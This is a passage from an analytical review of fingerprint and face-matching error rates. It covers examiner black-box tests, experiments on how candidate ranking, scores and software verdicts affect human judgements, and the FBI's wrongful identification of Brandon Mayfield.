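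Close non-matches, which are similar-looking prints from different sources, seem to be rare. Eldridge and colleagues set out to build a library of them because they take so long to find. Ten experts picked areas of skin where they expected lookalikes, such as the places where ridges from three directions meet, and laboratories in several countries searched for them. In a test described by the National Institute of Justice, 56 experts judged 200 pairs, half of them close non-matches, and were right in 91 percent of 2,282 judgements. That figure doesn't separate false matches from false exclusions, so it doesn't give a rate for either.

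The experts in that test could generally tell when they were likely to be wrong. The 2011 false matches and a finding from Miami-Dade are less reassuring on this point. The Miami-Dade examiners made no false matches on the hardest group of latents, where they tended to answer "inconclusive" instead. Examiners can see that a smudged print calls for care, but they may have no such warning when a fairly clear print comes from the wrong finger.

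### The 2025 test with a larger gallery

By 2021 the FBI had replaced its old search system with a more accurate one, Next Generation Identification, and the number of fingers on file had grown from 580 million to 1.28 billion. The number of images had grown even more, because the old system kept one rolled print of each finger and the new one searches several. The draft instructions for the *Latent Print Examiner Black Box 2022 Study* justify a new test on the grounds that closer lookalikes on the candidate lists might lead examiners to make more mistakes.

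*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* reports a test in which 156 practising examiners were each assigned 100 pairs to judge, 80 nonmated and 20 mated, without knowing the proportions. According to To and Cuellar, the latents came from 150 fingers of 23 people. The plan was to pair each latent once with its true source and once with a print from somebody else, but a file-naming error turned one mated pair into a nonmated one, leaving 149 mated and 151 nonmated pairs.

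The draft instructions limited the test to examiners from US government agencies who had done casework in the previous two years. Participants used a website that showed one pair at a time, along with which finger the exemplar came from, what surface the latent came from and how the laboratory had processed the latent. They could zoom, rotate the images and change the contrast, but could not change an answer after submitting it. They were instructed to take as much care as in casework.

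The examiners gave 14,224 responses.

| Response | Mated pairs | Nonmated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% (false matches) |
| Exclusion | 4.2% (false exclusions) | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| No value | 15.8% | 17.2% |

One participant made most of the false matches. There were 11,394 responses to nonmated pairs, and the false match rate rounds to 0.2 percent, so there were between 18 and 28 false matches and this participant made at least 10. For someone who saw about 80 nonmated pairs, that is a false match rate of at least 12 percent. The other participants together made at most 13 false matches, a rate of about 0.1 percent.

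Dropping this person and reporting 0.1 percent as the true rate would be a mistake, because the participants were practising examiners, and if one in 156 is this unreliable, that matters for casework. It would be just as misleading to give 0.2 percent as a typical examiner's chance of wrongly identifying a nonmated pair, because that average depends heavily on whether such a person happens to sign up. A test of 156 people can't show how common such examiners are.

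Examiners also differ in less extreme ways. Two examiners may see the same amount of agreement between prints, but one calls it an identification and the other calls it inconclusive. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) attribute much of the disagreement between examiners to such differences in personal thresholds. In the 2011 test, individual examiners reached a definite conclusion on 15 to 64 percent of mated pairs.

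### Undecided and missing answers

An "inconclusive" answer on a nonmated pair lowers the false match rate if it stays in the total. In the 2025 test, examiners reached a definite conclusion in only 70.0 percent of their responses to nonmated pairs, made up of 69.8 percent exclusions and 0.2 percent false matches. Over definite conclusions alone, the false match rate is

$$\frac{0.2}{70.0}\approx 0.3\text{ percent}$$

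The same choice affects comparisons between tests. The well-known 7.5 percent for false exclusions in 2011 leaves out latents that the examiner found unusable, while the 4.2 percent in 2025 includes them. The published counts make it possible to put both tests on the same footing:

| Responses in the total | False matches, 2011 | False matches, 2025 | False exclusions, 2011 | False exclusions, 2025 |
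|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.11% | 0.2% | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| All except "no value" | 0.12% | 0.2% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Definite conclusions only | 0.15% | 0.3% | 14.2% | 6.3% |

The choice makes little difference to the rate of false matches but much more to the rate of false exclusions, because examiners left so many mated pairs undecided in 2011. When they reached a definite conclusion on a mated pair, they were wrong about one time in seven.

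Researchers disagree about whether the total used to calculate an error rate should include inconclusive answers. In *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, Kukucka (2022) criticized a test of handwriting examiners that reported 114 wrong judgements in 3,713, or 3.1 percent. Without the inconclusive answers the rate was 3.6 percent, and Kukucka argued that leaving them in amounts to counting them as correct. In *Reply to Kukucka*, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) said that they count inconclusive answers as neither errors nor correct, and that they had reported the rate Kukucka wanted alongside several others. Publishing every count, as the 2011 test did, largely settles the matter because readers can then calculate the rate they need, which for a juror is the one in the bottom row of the table.

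Inconclusive answers that lean the wrong way are a harder problem. In the 2011 test, examiners could answer "inconclusive" and add that the prints had corresponding features, meaning the evidence favoured a common source but wasn't strong enough for an identification. They did so in 120 of the 4,083 nonmated comparisons (2.9 percent), 20 times the number of false matches. Under the test's definition, none of these answers was an error, but police who received one as a lead would have been looking at the wrong person.

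Missing answers can distort an error rate more than inconclusive ones, because readers often can't see them. Suppose examiners receive 1,000 nonmated pairs and make false matches on 10 percent of the 100 hardest and none on the rest. The false match rate is 1 percent. If they skip half of the hard pairs, they make 5 false matches in 950 answers, and the rate falls to about 0.5 percent even though the examiners are no more accurate.

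*Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) found only two such studies whose published data were detailed enough to calculate how many answers were missing. Its simulations of a test on bullets show that the usual way of reporting responses can be badly misleading.

The fingerprint tests differ a good deal in how many examiners dropped out or left pairs unanswered. In the 2011 test, almost every assigned pair in the analysis had an answer, but the researchers left out three examiners who sent in partial results, and a third of the people who had expressed interest never completed the test. Miami-Dade sent its first packet to 140 people. Of these, 109 returned it, and 88 of those 109 returned the second. In the 2025 test, about 1,400 of the expected 15,600 responses are missing. Examiners couldn't skip a pair or change the order, so they couldn't pick out the easy ones, though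 some may have given up when they reached a hard one.

### Whether a larger gallery leads to more errors

Koehler and Liu expect examiners to meet more close non-matches as databases grow and police search them more often. They conclude in their abstract that an identification may be worth much less as evidence when the risk of a close non-match is high. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues checked whether the false match rate was higher after the FBI's gallery had more than doubled and found no evidence that it was.

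The two positions conflict less than they seem to. At the 2011 rate, examiners in the 2025 test would have made about 12 false matches. They made between 18 and 28, or at most 13 if the one unreliable participant is excluded. These numbers are consistent with either no change or a moderate increase. "No evidence of an increase" is a fair description, but the test was too small to rule one out.

It wasn't a strong test of the effect of gallery size either. If strangers' scores follow a bell curve, enlarging the gallery from 580 million fingers to 1.28 billion raises the highest score only from about 5.9 to 6.0 standard deviations above the average. The better software may matter more, because it is less likely to miss a lookalike print already on file.

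The way researchers chose the pairs makes the comparison even less certain. An examiner deliberately chose almost half of the nonmated pairs in the 2011 test, which may have made it unusually hard for its time. The 2011 test also included neighbouring fingers from the same person, whereas all the nonmated exemplars in 2025 came from different people. This difference probably matters little, because the 2011 rate would still be about 0.14 percent without the neighbouring fingers.

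Neither test seems to have contained a pair as deceptive as the two in China. In the 2025 test, about 75 examiners judged each nonmated pair, so a pair that fooled 16 percent of them would have produced about 12 false matches. No pair produced more than one, and the same was true in 2011. A larger gallery could therefore be producing more highly deceptive pairs without changing these averages.

None of the 151 pairs was such a dangerous candidate, so if those pairs are typical of what a search returns, the share of dangerous candidates is unlikely to be above 2 percent. But even if only 1 in 1,000 of the FBI's roughly 24,800 monthly latent print searches turned up a pair like the Chinese ones, examiners would face about 25 such pairs a month.

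Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues also suggest that the rate may have stayed steady because agencies that knew about the danger took precautions. This is plausible. Tom, Knorr and Davis (2022), in *Next Generation Identification system*, describe how the FBI Laboratory tested the new matching software for possible use in casework. But if examiners had simply become more cautious, they would probably have reached fewer definite conclusions on nonmated pairs, and that share hardly changed, from 71.3 percent of responses in 2011 to 70.0 percent in 2025. On mated pairs, identifications rose from 32 to 63 percent, though the 2011 prints were deliberately poor. Examiners might still have become stricter about the few nonmated pairs that look most alike, which totals like these wouldn't show.

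To find out whether the precautions work, researchers would have to compare agencies that use them with agencies that don't, on the same pairs, and know which procedures the examiners followed. Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025) point out in *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* that fingerprint examiners have no standard method, so an error rate from these tests describes a mixture of unknown procedures. They add that the case for fingerprint examination still rests on a handful of such tests under a narrow set of conditions. PCAST relied on only two, the 2011 test and the Miami-Dade test.

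The examiners in all these tests also knew they were being tested. Ulery and colleagues thought some participants may have tried especially hard because of the public controversy over fingerprints, while others may have taken the test less seriously than a real case. Most of their participants were volunteers, who may be better than average or at least more confident. None of this explains the high rates in China, where the examiners also knew about the test. Compulsory participation there may have brought in weaker agencies, but the results on the reused pair indicate that this had at most a modest effect.

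There are more serious problems with applying the 0.1 or 0.2 percent rates to casework. The examiners volunteered and knew they were being tested, and in both FBI tests they saw a single candidate for each latent print, not a ranked list.

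## Experiments that change the candidate list or the match score

An examiner who works through a candidate list usually sees the software's ranking and match scores as well as the prints. Some face-matching systems also display a verdict, "match" or "mismatch". This information could mislead examiners, but it could also help them, because it is some evidence of whether the images match. To find out how much people rely on it, researchers change the order, the score or the verdict while keeping the images the same, and check whether people's answers change.

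### Moving the true match up and down the list

Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, ran such an experiment with 23 working fingerprint examiners who did not know they were in a study. They received the test prints as part of their normal work, through software for remote casework. A journal article followed in 2012.

For the first of three experiments, the researchers took 160 latents of medium or low quality and searched each one against the prints of about 3,000 people. Half of the searches returned 10 candidates and half returned 20. The researchers then made five versions of each list. One had no true match, and the others had it in first place, near the top, low down or last. Examiners got different versions, so the same pair of prints appeared in different positions for different examiners. They had to reach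 a conclusion on every candidate, even after finding a match. Each examiner made 2,400 comparisons, for a total of 55,200. About half of the lists contained the true match, whereas most searches in real casework find no match.

Examiners missed the true match, by excluding it or calling it inconclusive, 27.4 percent of the time.

| Position of the true match | Missed |
|---|---|
| First | 26.2% |
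| Second (of 10) or third (of 20) | 28.3% |
| Eighth (of 10) or fifteenth (of 20) | 31.3% |
| Last | 26.3% |

Position made no significant difference to misses (p = .336). If position had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in three.

Examiners spent longest on the true match when it came first on the list, and they missed it more often in shorter comparisons. Among quick comparisons, they missed it more often when it was lower on the list (interaction between position and time, p = .007). Dror and Wertheim conclude that examiners give lower candidates less time and miss matches as a result. Time pressure seems to matter with faces too. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that people rely more on automation when they are short of time.

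A sceptical statistician might give the interaction little weight, though, and would have good reasons. Nobody assigned examiners to be quick or slow, so a short look may only mean that the print already seemed a poor match. The researchers combined the three lower positions after seeing that comparison times at the top position differed from those at the others. The fitted curves also cross, so for slow comparisons the published model predicts more misses at the top position than at the lower ones, which is hard to explain by neglect of the lower candidates.

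The other two experiments used new prints, and their results conflict. In the second, shuffling the candidates raised the odds of missing the true match by nearly half (p = .004). But the scores stayed where they were on the list, so a true match that moved down also got a lower score, and either change could have caused the increase. In the third, which varied both order and scores, the position of the true match had no clear effect on misses (p = .884) or on comparison time (p = .299). With only one clear result in three experiments, the evidence that a low position makes examiners miss a match is weak, though the effect may well be real.

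### False matches at the top of the list

The examiners made 49 false matches in the first experiment, mostly on candidates in the first two positions. That is 0.09 percent of the nonmated comparisons, close to the 0.1 percent from the FBI's 2011 test, although a gallery of 3,000 people contains far fewer lookalikes. In some lists, an examiner had identified more than one print, which the researchers thought might be a slip such as a double click. Removing those lists left 12 false matches, also concentrated near the top.

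Dror and Wertheim attribute the clustering to the order of the list, but it could also occur because the top candidates look most like the latent. The first experiment moved only the true match, so the other candidates stayed in the software's order, with the closest lookalikes first.

They reply that false matches also occurred on lists that contained the true match. If similarity alone were responsible, they argue, examiners would make false matches only when the true match was absent, because otherwise it would be the most similar print on the list. This doesn't follow, because a smeared latent can look more like a stranger's print than like another print of the same finger. These examiners also failed to identify more than a quarter of the true matches they saw, and an examiner who doesn't recognise the true match can still mistake the closest lookalike for it.

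The numbers are also very small. On 20-candidate lists that contained the true match, there were four false matches, all in the first two positions and all above the true match. But the examiner had identified more than one print on each of those lists, so excluding the possible slips removes all four. On 10-candidate lists that contained the true match, the clustering was not statistically significant with the possible slips (p = .087) or without them (p = .100).

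Results from the shuffled lists in the second experiment could have settled the question, because the print at the top of a shuffled list is no more similar to the latent than any other. False matches again clustered at the top across shuffled and unshuffled lists combined, but Dror and Wertheim did not report the positions for shuffled lists alone.

In their published model, false matches on the 10-candidate lists were more likely when the list was shuffled (p = .025). Yet across shuffled and unshuffled lists together, the odds of a false match fell by about 70 percent with each step down the list. The odds could hardly have fallen so steeply if the false matches on shuffled lists had been spread evenly from top to bottom, so a higher position probably does make a false match more likely. But this rests on 16 errors, and the researchers did not remove possible slips this time.

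Later accounts overstate the evidence for this finding. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) says the study randomised the order of the search results and found that examiners more often identified whichever print was at the top. But the first experiment did not randomise the order, and the second did so for only some lists.

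### Changing the score

Dror and Wertheim also widened the gap between high and low scores on some lists. This had no clear overall effect on misses in the second experiment (p = .186) or the third (p = .467). Examiners in the third experiment looked longer at candidates with higher scores, so they had not ignored the scores altogether.

Stewart and Kukucka tested made-up scores on 149 members of the public. Each participant compared a photograph of a robbery suspect with three similar-looking faces, none of which was the suspect's. The researchers always used scores of 98, 90 and 84, supposedly from software, and randomly assigned them to the three faces. The participants rated each face for similarity on a scale from 1 to 7, then chose one or none.

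| Score shown | Average similarity rating | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

People rated faces with higher scores as more similar but chose each face about equally often. The first face always had a score of 98 and the last always had 84, so the order could explain the difference in ratings instead. The even split in choices is evidence that neither order nor score affected them, but it can't rule out a moderate effect. Only 110 people chose a face, so the true share for the top face could be anywhere from about 26 to 43 percent. The scores were also all high, and a gap between 98 and 40 might have had a larger effect.

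In a second task, the participants saw invented facts about each person instead of a score. Of the 84 who chose a face, 51.2 percent picked the man with convictions for similar crimes, 26.2 percent the man who had been in prison at the time of the robbery, and 22.6 percent the man who had served in the military. So facts unrelated to the face changed the participants' choices, although the scores attributed to the software had not. The two tasks aren't strictly comparable, because the faces were of White men in one and Black men in the other, and most participants were White.

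Police software in Italy returns 50 faces with a similarity percentage for each, and officers are sometimes told to disregard the percentages. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, gave such lists to 180 untrained people. Some saw percentages, some saw them with advice to ignore them, and some saw none. These differences had no significant overall effect on correct or false choices.

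The results from one layout give some cause for doubt. When faces appeared one at a time and the right person was absent, participants wrongly picked someone on 24 percent of lists without percentages, 44 percent with percentages, and 52 percent with percentages and advice to ignore them. The figures for the grid layout were 31, 30 and 22 percent. Each figure comes from only 20 people, and the difference between layouts was not statistically significant (p = .080). The software had also ranked the faces by similarity, so removing the percentages may not have hidden which faces ranked highest.

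### Stating a verdict

People respond more reliably to a plain "same" or "different" label. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020), 343 volunteers who passed a screening question judged 12 pairs of faces. Some saw no label. Others saw "same person" or "different people" above each pair and were told that a computer, or another person, had already made that judgment. In fact, the researchers showed each pair with "same" to half of these volunteers and with "different" to the other half, so the labels carried no information.

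| Label shown | True matches recognised | False matches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

The labels changed how much similarity volunteers required before calling two photographs the same person, but didn't make them noticeably worse at telling faces apart. A label from a computer had the same effect as one from a human, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces (18 percent) than a computer's (8 percent). A colleague's opinion therefore poses much the same problem as a computer's output.

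Because the labels were assigned at random, the table also shows separately how much right advice helped and how much wrong advice hurt. Averaged over mated and nonmated pairs, volunteers were right about 75.5 percent of the time without a label, 77.5 percent with a correct one and 70.5 percent with a wrong one, a gain of 2 points from right advice and a loss of 5 from wrong advice. If those figures held generally, advice would have to be right more than 5/7 of the time, or about 71 percent, to do more good than harm. The figures are rough because the unlabelled answers came from a different group of people, but they do not support the idea that people simply copy the machine, since most answers stayed the same whatever the label said.

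In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) used a real face-matching program that was right on about 93 percent of pairs. In their first experiment, 94 people did better on average with its help than without, at least when they believed it was 95 percent accurate or knew nothing about its accuracy. But they performed 19.3 percent better when the program was right than when it was wrong, and in a later experiment the gap was 29.2 percent.

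These gaps are much larger than the 7 points in the Howard experiment, and probably exaggerate the effect of the advice. The program's mistakes were mostly genuine ones, on pairs with scores close to its cut-off, and such pairs may be harder for people too. Random labels avoid this problem but are less informative about the mistakes that real software makes, which may be difficult to catch. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* argues that a reviewer can easily see when a mask or a poor photograph has made the software miss a match, but will struggle with a false match, because the two people probably do look alike.

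Adding a similarity percentage to the verdict did little to help people spot the program's mistakes. Kokje and colleagues found that it made people more confident in their answers but raised overall accuracy by only 1.13 percent, and all of that gain was on pairs where the program was right. In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) compared a score alone with a verdict alone. People were equally accurate with either, but the verdict made them more inclined to answer "match" and overconfident on difficult pairs.

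### Doing worse than the machine alone

People can also rely on the software too little. The program that Mueller and colleagues used was right on all 160 pairs, and they told participants that it had been over 99.9 percent accurate on similar tests. Anyone who copied its answers would have had a perfect score, but nobody got one. Participants answered first on their own and then again with the program's help, so some may have been reluctant to change their minds.

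Mueller and colleagues also describe earlier experiments by Carragher and Hancock, in which people improved with help from accurate software but still did far worse than the software alone. They overturned many of its correct decisions and failed to catch its errors. In experiments by Kokje and colleagues, the average person with help also never beat the program. Some individuals did, but in the first experiment 30 of the 94 also beat it without help, so their success wasn't necessarily due to teamwork.

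People in these experiments follow the software on some pairs where it is wrong and reject it on others where it is right, so they are not simply deferring to it. If they were, they would be as accurate as the software. A human check adds accuracy only if the person can tell when the software is wrong, and nothing in these experiments suggests that most people can.

Nearly all the participants were untrained, and they faced no consequences for being wrong. Experienced examiners might be harder to sway. They might also be more willing to overrule the software because they have more confidence in their own judgement.

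### When the thing to be found is rare

Most of these experiments use equal numbers of matches and mismatches, but border officers hardly ever meet an impostor, and fingerprint examiners find the true source on only a minority of their lists. Rarity lowers precision and may also change the error rates themselves, because people who rarely see something come to expect that it isn't there.

The clearest evidence that people miss a larger share of mismatches when mismatches are rare comes from a 2014 face-matching experiment by Papesh and Goldinger. As Mueller and colleagues report it, participants missed about 25 percent of mismatches when half the pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50 percent when a tenth were. Other researchers found no such drop in accuracy. Kokje and colleagues suggest that feedback may explain the difference, since Papesh and Goldinger told participants whether each answer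 was right and the others did not.

Kokje and colleagues ran their own test with a computer's advice on screen. Mismatches made up 50, 10 or 5 percent of the pairs, and the 78 participants didn't know the proportions. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but that is not very reassuring, because with 5 percent mismatches a person who always answers "match" is right on 95 percent of pairs and catches no impostors. The 10 percent condition also had only four mismatched pairs and the 5 percent condition only two, so the results depended heavily on how difficult those pairs were. Participants became more willing to answer "match" when mismatches were rare, as they had in several earlier studies.

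Matches are the norm at a border, so people checking faces there come to expect them and make false matches. On a candidate list, nearly everyone is the wrong person. If examiners react to the rarity of matches in the same way, they will exclude more readily, making more false exclusions and fewer false matches. Dror and Wertheim's examiners missed 27.4 percent of true matches when half of their lists contained one, so the miss rate in casework could be higher. This extrapolates from pairs of faces to lists of fingerprints.

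### Hiding the scores and shuffling the list

In 2023 Gibb and Riemen proposed "to remove the score and shuffle the candidate list for comparison", a proposal that Stewart and Kukucka quote with approval. The examiner would then judge from the prints alone. Dror and Wertheim thought it "far from clear" that hiding the ranking was a good idea until someone had tested whether the ranking helps examiners more than it biases them.

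How much time shuffling adds depends on when examiners stop searching the list. Suppose a list has 20 candidates, 1 list in 10 contains the true source, and the software ranks the source first in 80 percent of those cases, roughly as in the FBI's identifications around 2004. An examiner who starts at the top and stops at the match needs about 3 comparisons to find it on a ranked list (if the remaining matches are spread evenly) and 10.5 on a shuffled one. But the nine lists in ten without the source take 20 comparisons either way, so the average rises only from 18.3 to about 19, or 4 percent. If examiners must reach a conclusion on every candidate, as Dror and Wertheim's examiners had to, shuffling adds no comparisons. It would add a lot of time only where examiners normally stop after the first few candidates, because they would now have to look at all 20.

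The loss of information is more serious. In the same example, suppose that the examiner identifies 63 percent of true sources and makes a false match on 0.1 percent of other candidates, wherever they are on the list. In 100,000 searches, the results would be:

| Software's ranking of the candidate | Correct identifications | False matches | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5,040 | 92 | 98% |
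| Second to twentieth | 1,260 | 1,898 | 40% |
| All candidates | 6,300 | 1,990 | 76% |

An identification of the top candidate is much more trustworthy than one from further down, because most of the true sources are at the top. If the list were shuffled and the ranking not recorded, nobody could tell which kind of identification an examiner had made. The example exaggerates the difference, since lower candidates resemble the latent less and should each produce fewer false matches. Still, the ranking is evidence, so a laboratory that shuffles its lists should keep a record of the original order.

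To do that, Stewart and Kukucka propose that examiners record a decision first, then see the software's figures and document any change. Some of the trade-off remains. Kokje (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found that delaying the computer's advice and showing it selectively made people less likely to follow it when it was wrong, but also when it was right. Howard and colleagues mention another option, in which the examiner and the software reach independent decisions and a third party combines them.

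Shuffling also would not make the comparisons easier. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on almost exactly the kind of list that Gibb and Riemen have in mind. Software searched more than a million Australian passport photographs for faces similar to an applicant's, and participants saw eight candidates in random order. Half of the lists contained an older photograph of the applicant. With 18 seconds per list, students were right 47.6 percent of the time, and passport officers who used the software at work were right 48.1 percent of the time. Answering "not here" every time would have been right on 50 percent of lists.

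Seven specialist facial examiners were 69.1 percent accurate. They picked fewer wrong faces than the other participants but missed the right one about as often. Length of service made no difference to accuracy for either officers or specialists. The participants had no ranking or score to mislead them, so their errors must have come from the difficulty of the faces and perhaps the time limit. Choosing and training better examiners might prevent more errors than redesigning the candidate list.

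If a laboratory wants to hide something from examiners, the strongest case is for hiding any stated verdict until the examiner has decided. Randomly assigned verdicts changed people's answers, although the evidence comes from untrained people judging faces, and fingerprint searches normally give no verdict. The case for shuffling the candidate list is weaker, but its evidence comes from real examiners. Candidate order probably causes some false matches, while its effect on misses is inconsistent. There is evidence that match scores influence similarity ratings and viewing time, but no consistent evidence that they change the final decision. Hiding scores has little downside if they stay on file, but it may not prevent many errors.

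A better experiment would be simple to design. Researchers would give examiners fully shuffled lists from a very large gallery, with real close non-matches, and report where on those lists the false matches fell.

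## Investigations of wrongful identifications

Experiments usually end when the examiner gives an answer, but in a real case colleagues, police officers and judges can still catch a mistake. The best-documented failure to do so is the case of Brandon Mayfield, the Oregon lawyer whom the FBI wrongly linked to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General, reconstructs the error almost day by day.

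### How the FBI identified the wrong man

Bombs on trains in Madrid killed about 200 people on 11 March 2004. Near one of the stations, Spanish police found a stolen van containing a plastic bag of detonators, and the bag had two usable fingerprints on it. They sent images of the prints to the FBI, and on 15 March an examiner, Terry Green, searched for them in three databases.

The Inspector General's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case* confirms that Mayfield was fourth on a list of 20 candidates for one of the two prints. He was in the criminal database because police had arrested him as a teenager, though he was not convicted. Green, who did not yet know the candidate's name, concluded that the print came from Mayfield's left index finger. He then stopped comparing the other candidates, as was the laboratory's normal practice. He also established that the other usable print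 on the bag was not Mayfield's.

Green's unit chief, Michael Wieners, asked John Massey, a retired FBI examiner with 35 years of experience, to verify the identification. Massey knew Green's conclusion and agreed with it on 19 March. Wieners agreed too, without doing a full examination himself, although part of the latent had given him "heartburn from the get-go" because nothing in Mayfield's print matched it. Two other examiners looked informally and noticed differences, but neither had time to study the prints properly, and at most one mentioned a concern in passing. Another supervisor checked the written report's format but not the comparison.

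The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance and secretly searched his home and office. On 13 April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was "negativo". Two days later, without asking for their reasons, the laboratory told the FBI's counterterrorism staff that it was "absolutely confident". Wieners flew to Madrid to explain the identification. The Spanish examiners had found eight points of agreement but also differences that troubled them, and by their own account they agreed only to look again. But the FBI's sworn statement to a judge implied that the explanation had satisfied them.

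Agents arrested Mayfield on 6 May, after reporters began asking about an American suspect. They held him as a material witness, which did not require a criminal charge. The judge appointed an outside expert, Kenneth Moses, whom Mayfield's lawyers had picked from three names recommended by the FBI Laboratory. On 19 May Moses testified that the print was Mayfield's.

The same day, the FBI learned that the Spanish police had matched the print to the right middle finger of an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. The police had found Daoud's name in papers from a building where other suspects had blown themselves up, and they had his fingerprints on file because of an immigration offence. Mayfield went home on 20 May after two weeks in detention. Four days later the FBI withdrew the identification and apologised.

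The FBI's examiners disagreed at first, even with Daoud's prints available. Some still favoured Mayfield, others favoured Daoud, and others thought the latent was two overlapping prints, one from each man. The laboratory declared the latent of no value, and identified Daoud as its source only some weeks later.

### Why experienced examiners got it wrong

*Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes* begins with the unusual similarity of the prints. Green charted 15 points where the latent print agreed with Mayfield's fingerprint, and other FBI examiners later used 10 of the same points to identify Daoud. At those 10 points, ridges ended or split in about the same places on both men's fingers, with the same number of ridges in between. The inspectors knew of no earlier example of two different fingers sharing more than eight or nine such points.

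They considered such close non-matches a particular hazard of large database searches. Ken Smith, who had spent 14 years on a board that investigated mistakes by certified examiners, told the inspectors that he had come across 25 to 30 erroneous identifications, and that all but one had followed a computer search. His count would be stronger evidence of this hazard if he could also have said what share of correct identifications began with a search.

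The other five of Green's 15 points did not exist on Daoud's finger, and the latent print was blurred or ambiguous where Green had marked them. The inspectors concluded that Green had reasoned backwards from Mayfield's clear print to the unclear latent.

There is unusually good evidence for this, because Green had marked seven points for the computer before he saw Mayfield's print, and none of the five imaginary points was among them. After seeing it, he changed the type or position of five of the seven, which made them match Mayfield's print better. Daoud's print later confirmed that Green's first reading had been right for four of those five.

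The FBI's examiners believed they had 15 points, which made the identification look safer than it was. FBI rules required a supervisor's written approval only if an identification rested on fewer than 12. Some experts favoured 12 as a fixed minimum, but the inspectors thought the FBI would probably have made the same mistake under such a rule, because the examiners' count exceeded it.

The examiners treated finer details, such as pores, in much the same way. Wieners had found one pair of tiny dots "very persuasive". The dots appeared in one of Mayfield's prints on file, but not in another print of the same finger taken the same day or in the prints from his teenage arrest. None of the fine details the FBI relied on matched anything on Daoud's finger. The examiners had accepted the details that agreed with Mayfield's print and apparently dismissed the rest as distortion.

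They also explained away larger differences. The upper left of the latent did not match Mayfield's print at all, so they decided it came from a separate touch, either by another part of his finger or by somebody else. Yet the ridges on either side of the gap lined up, and the pressure looked the same. Green attributed differences in spacing to the finger slipping or twisting, but this could not adequately explain why some distances were longer in the latent than in Mayfield's print while others in roughly the same direction were shorter.

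The inspectors thought that each of these explanations might be plausible but that there were too many of them. If five explanations are independent and each is 80 percent likely, the chance that all five are true is only 33 percent.

### Whether verification was to blame

Massey knew Green's conclusion, and an international panel of fingerprint experts, which the FBI had assembled soon after the error, counted verification among the causes and called the later examinations "tainted". The inspectors concluded that there was too little evidence to say that the verification procedure had contributed. Massey had left no notes and declined an interview, but they found no sign that he had rushed or simply deferred to Green. They also noted that Moses, who had no FBI colleagues to contradict, had made the same mistake.

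Moses is a weaker counterexample than this suggests because, although he was free of pressure from colleagues, he knew what the FBI had concluded. He later described how his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". Wieners admitted that his high regard for Green and Massey had biased his review. The Spanish examiners also knew the FBI's conclusion but rejected it. Knowing the first answer may therefore make agreement more likely, but it does not guarantee it.

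The inspectors were still worried about verification in general. Wieners had been a unit chief since 2001, and in that time his unit had made thousands of identifications, but he had never had to settle a dispute between an examiner and a verifier. Perhaps the first examiners were very careful because they knew somebody would check their work, or perhaps the checks were catching very little. The FBI later announced plans for blind verification.

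### Mayfield's religion and the rest of the investigation

When the examiners first identified Mayfield, they did not know that he was a Muslim, although some people suspected that his religion had influenced the identification. By the time of the Spanish objection, they knew his religion, and they also knew that he had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody case.

The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General mainly blamed the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's overconfidence for the failure to catch the error. It concluded that Mayfield's religion was not the sole or primary cause, but that his religion and his work for that client had probably made the examiners less willing to reconsider. Wieners acknowledged that the laboratory might have been more sceptical about the identification if the suspect had not had this background.

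Because the FBI was already sure of the fingerprint, investigators also treated facts that might have counted in Mayfield's favour, or meant nothing, as signs of guilt. They found no record that he had travelled abroad, so the sworn statement suggested that he might have used a false name. After the secret searches, Mayfield and his wife began to suspect that somebody was watching them, and the US Attorney in Oregon gave Mayfield's apparent suspicion as one reason for arresting him.

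### What the case says about candidate lists

Three candidates had scored higher than Mayfield, so the case offers little support for the idea that examiners simply defer to the top of a candidate list. Some members of the international panel thought the examiners had trusted the software too much, but the inspectors rejected this explanation. Green had already found no match on the lists from the other two databases, and he had run searches on at least seven other latents from Madrid without identifying anyone. Mayfield was still near the top of the list, at fourth out of 20, and this may have influenced the examiners, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

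Green's decision to stop after finding a match probably made no difference either. Daoud's fingerprints came from a Spanish file and were apparently not in the FBI's databases, so the rest of the list would not have included his prints.

### Wrongful arrests after face searches

Nobody has published an equally detailed reconstruction of the recent wrongful arrests that followed facial recognition searches. Many of the details come from lawsuits, so they give only one side's account.

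One of these cases began in November 2023, when police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, responded to a report that a man had tried to lure a child out of a McDonald's. *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest*, from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Florida, gives the account of Robert Dillon, whom the ACLU represents. An employee of the local sheriff's office ran grainy surveillance images through a face search program, which returned Dillon as a possible match. The police put his photograph in a lineup, and a restaurant employee picked him out. They used the match and the lineup identification to obtain a warrant, and arrested him in August 2024.

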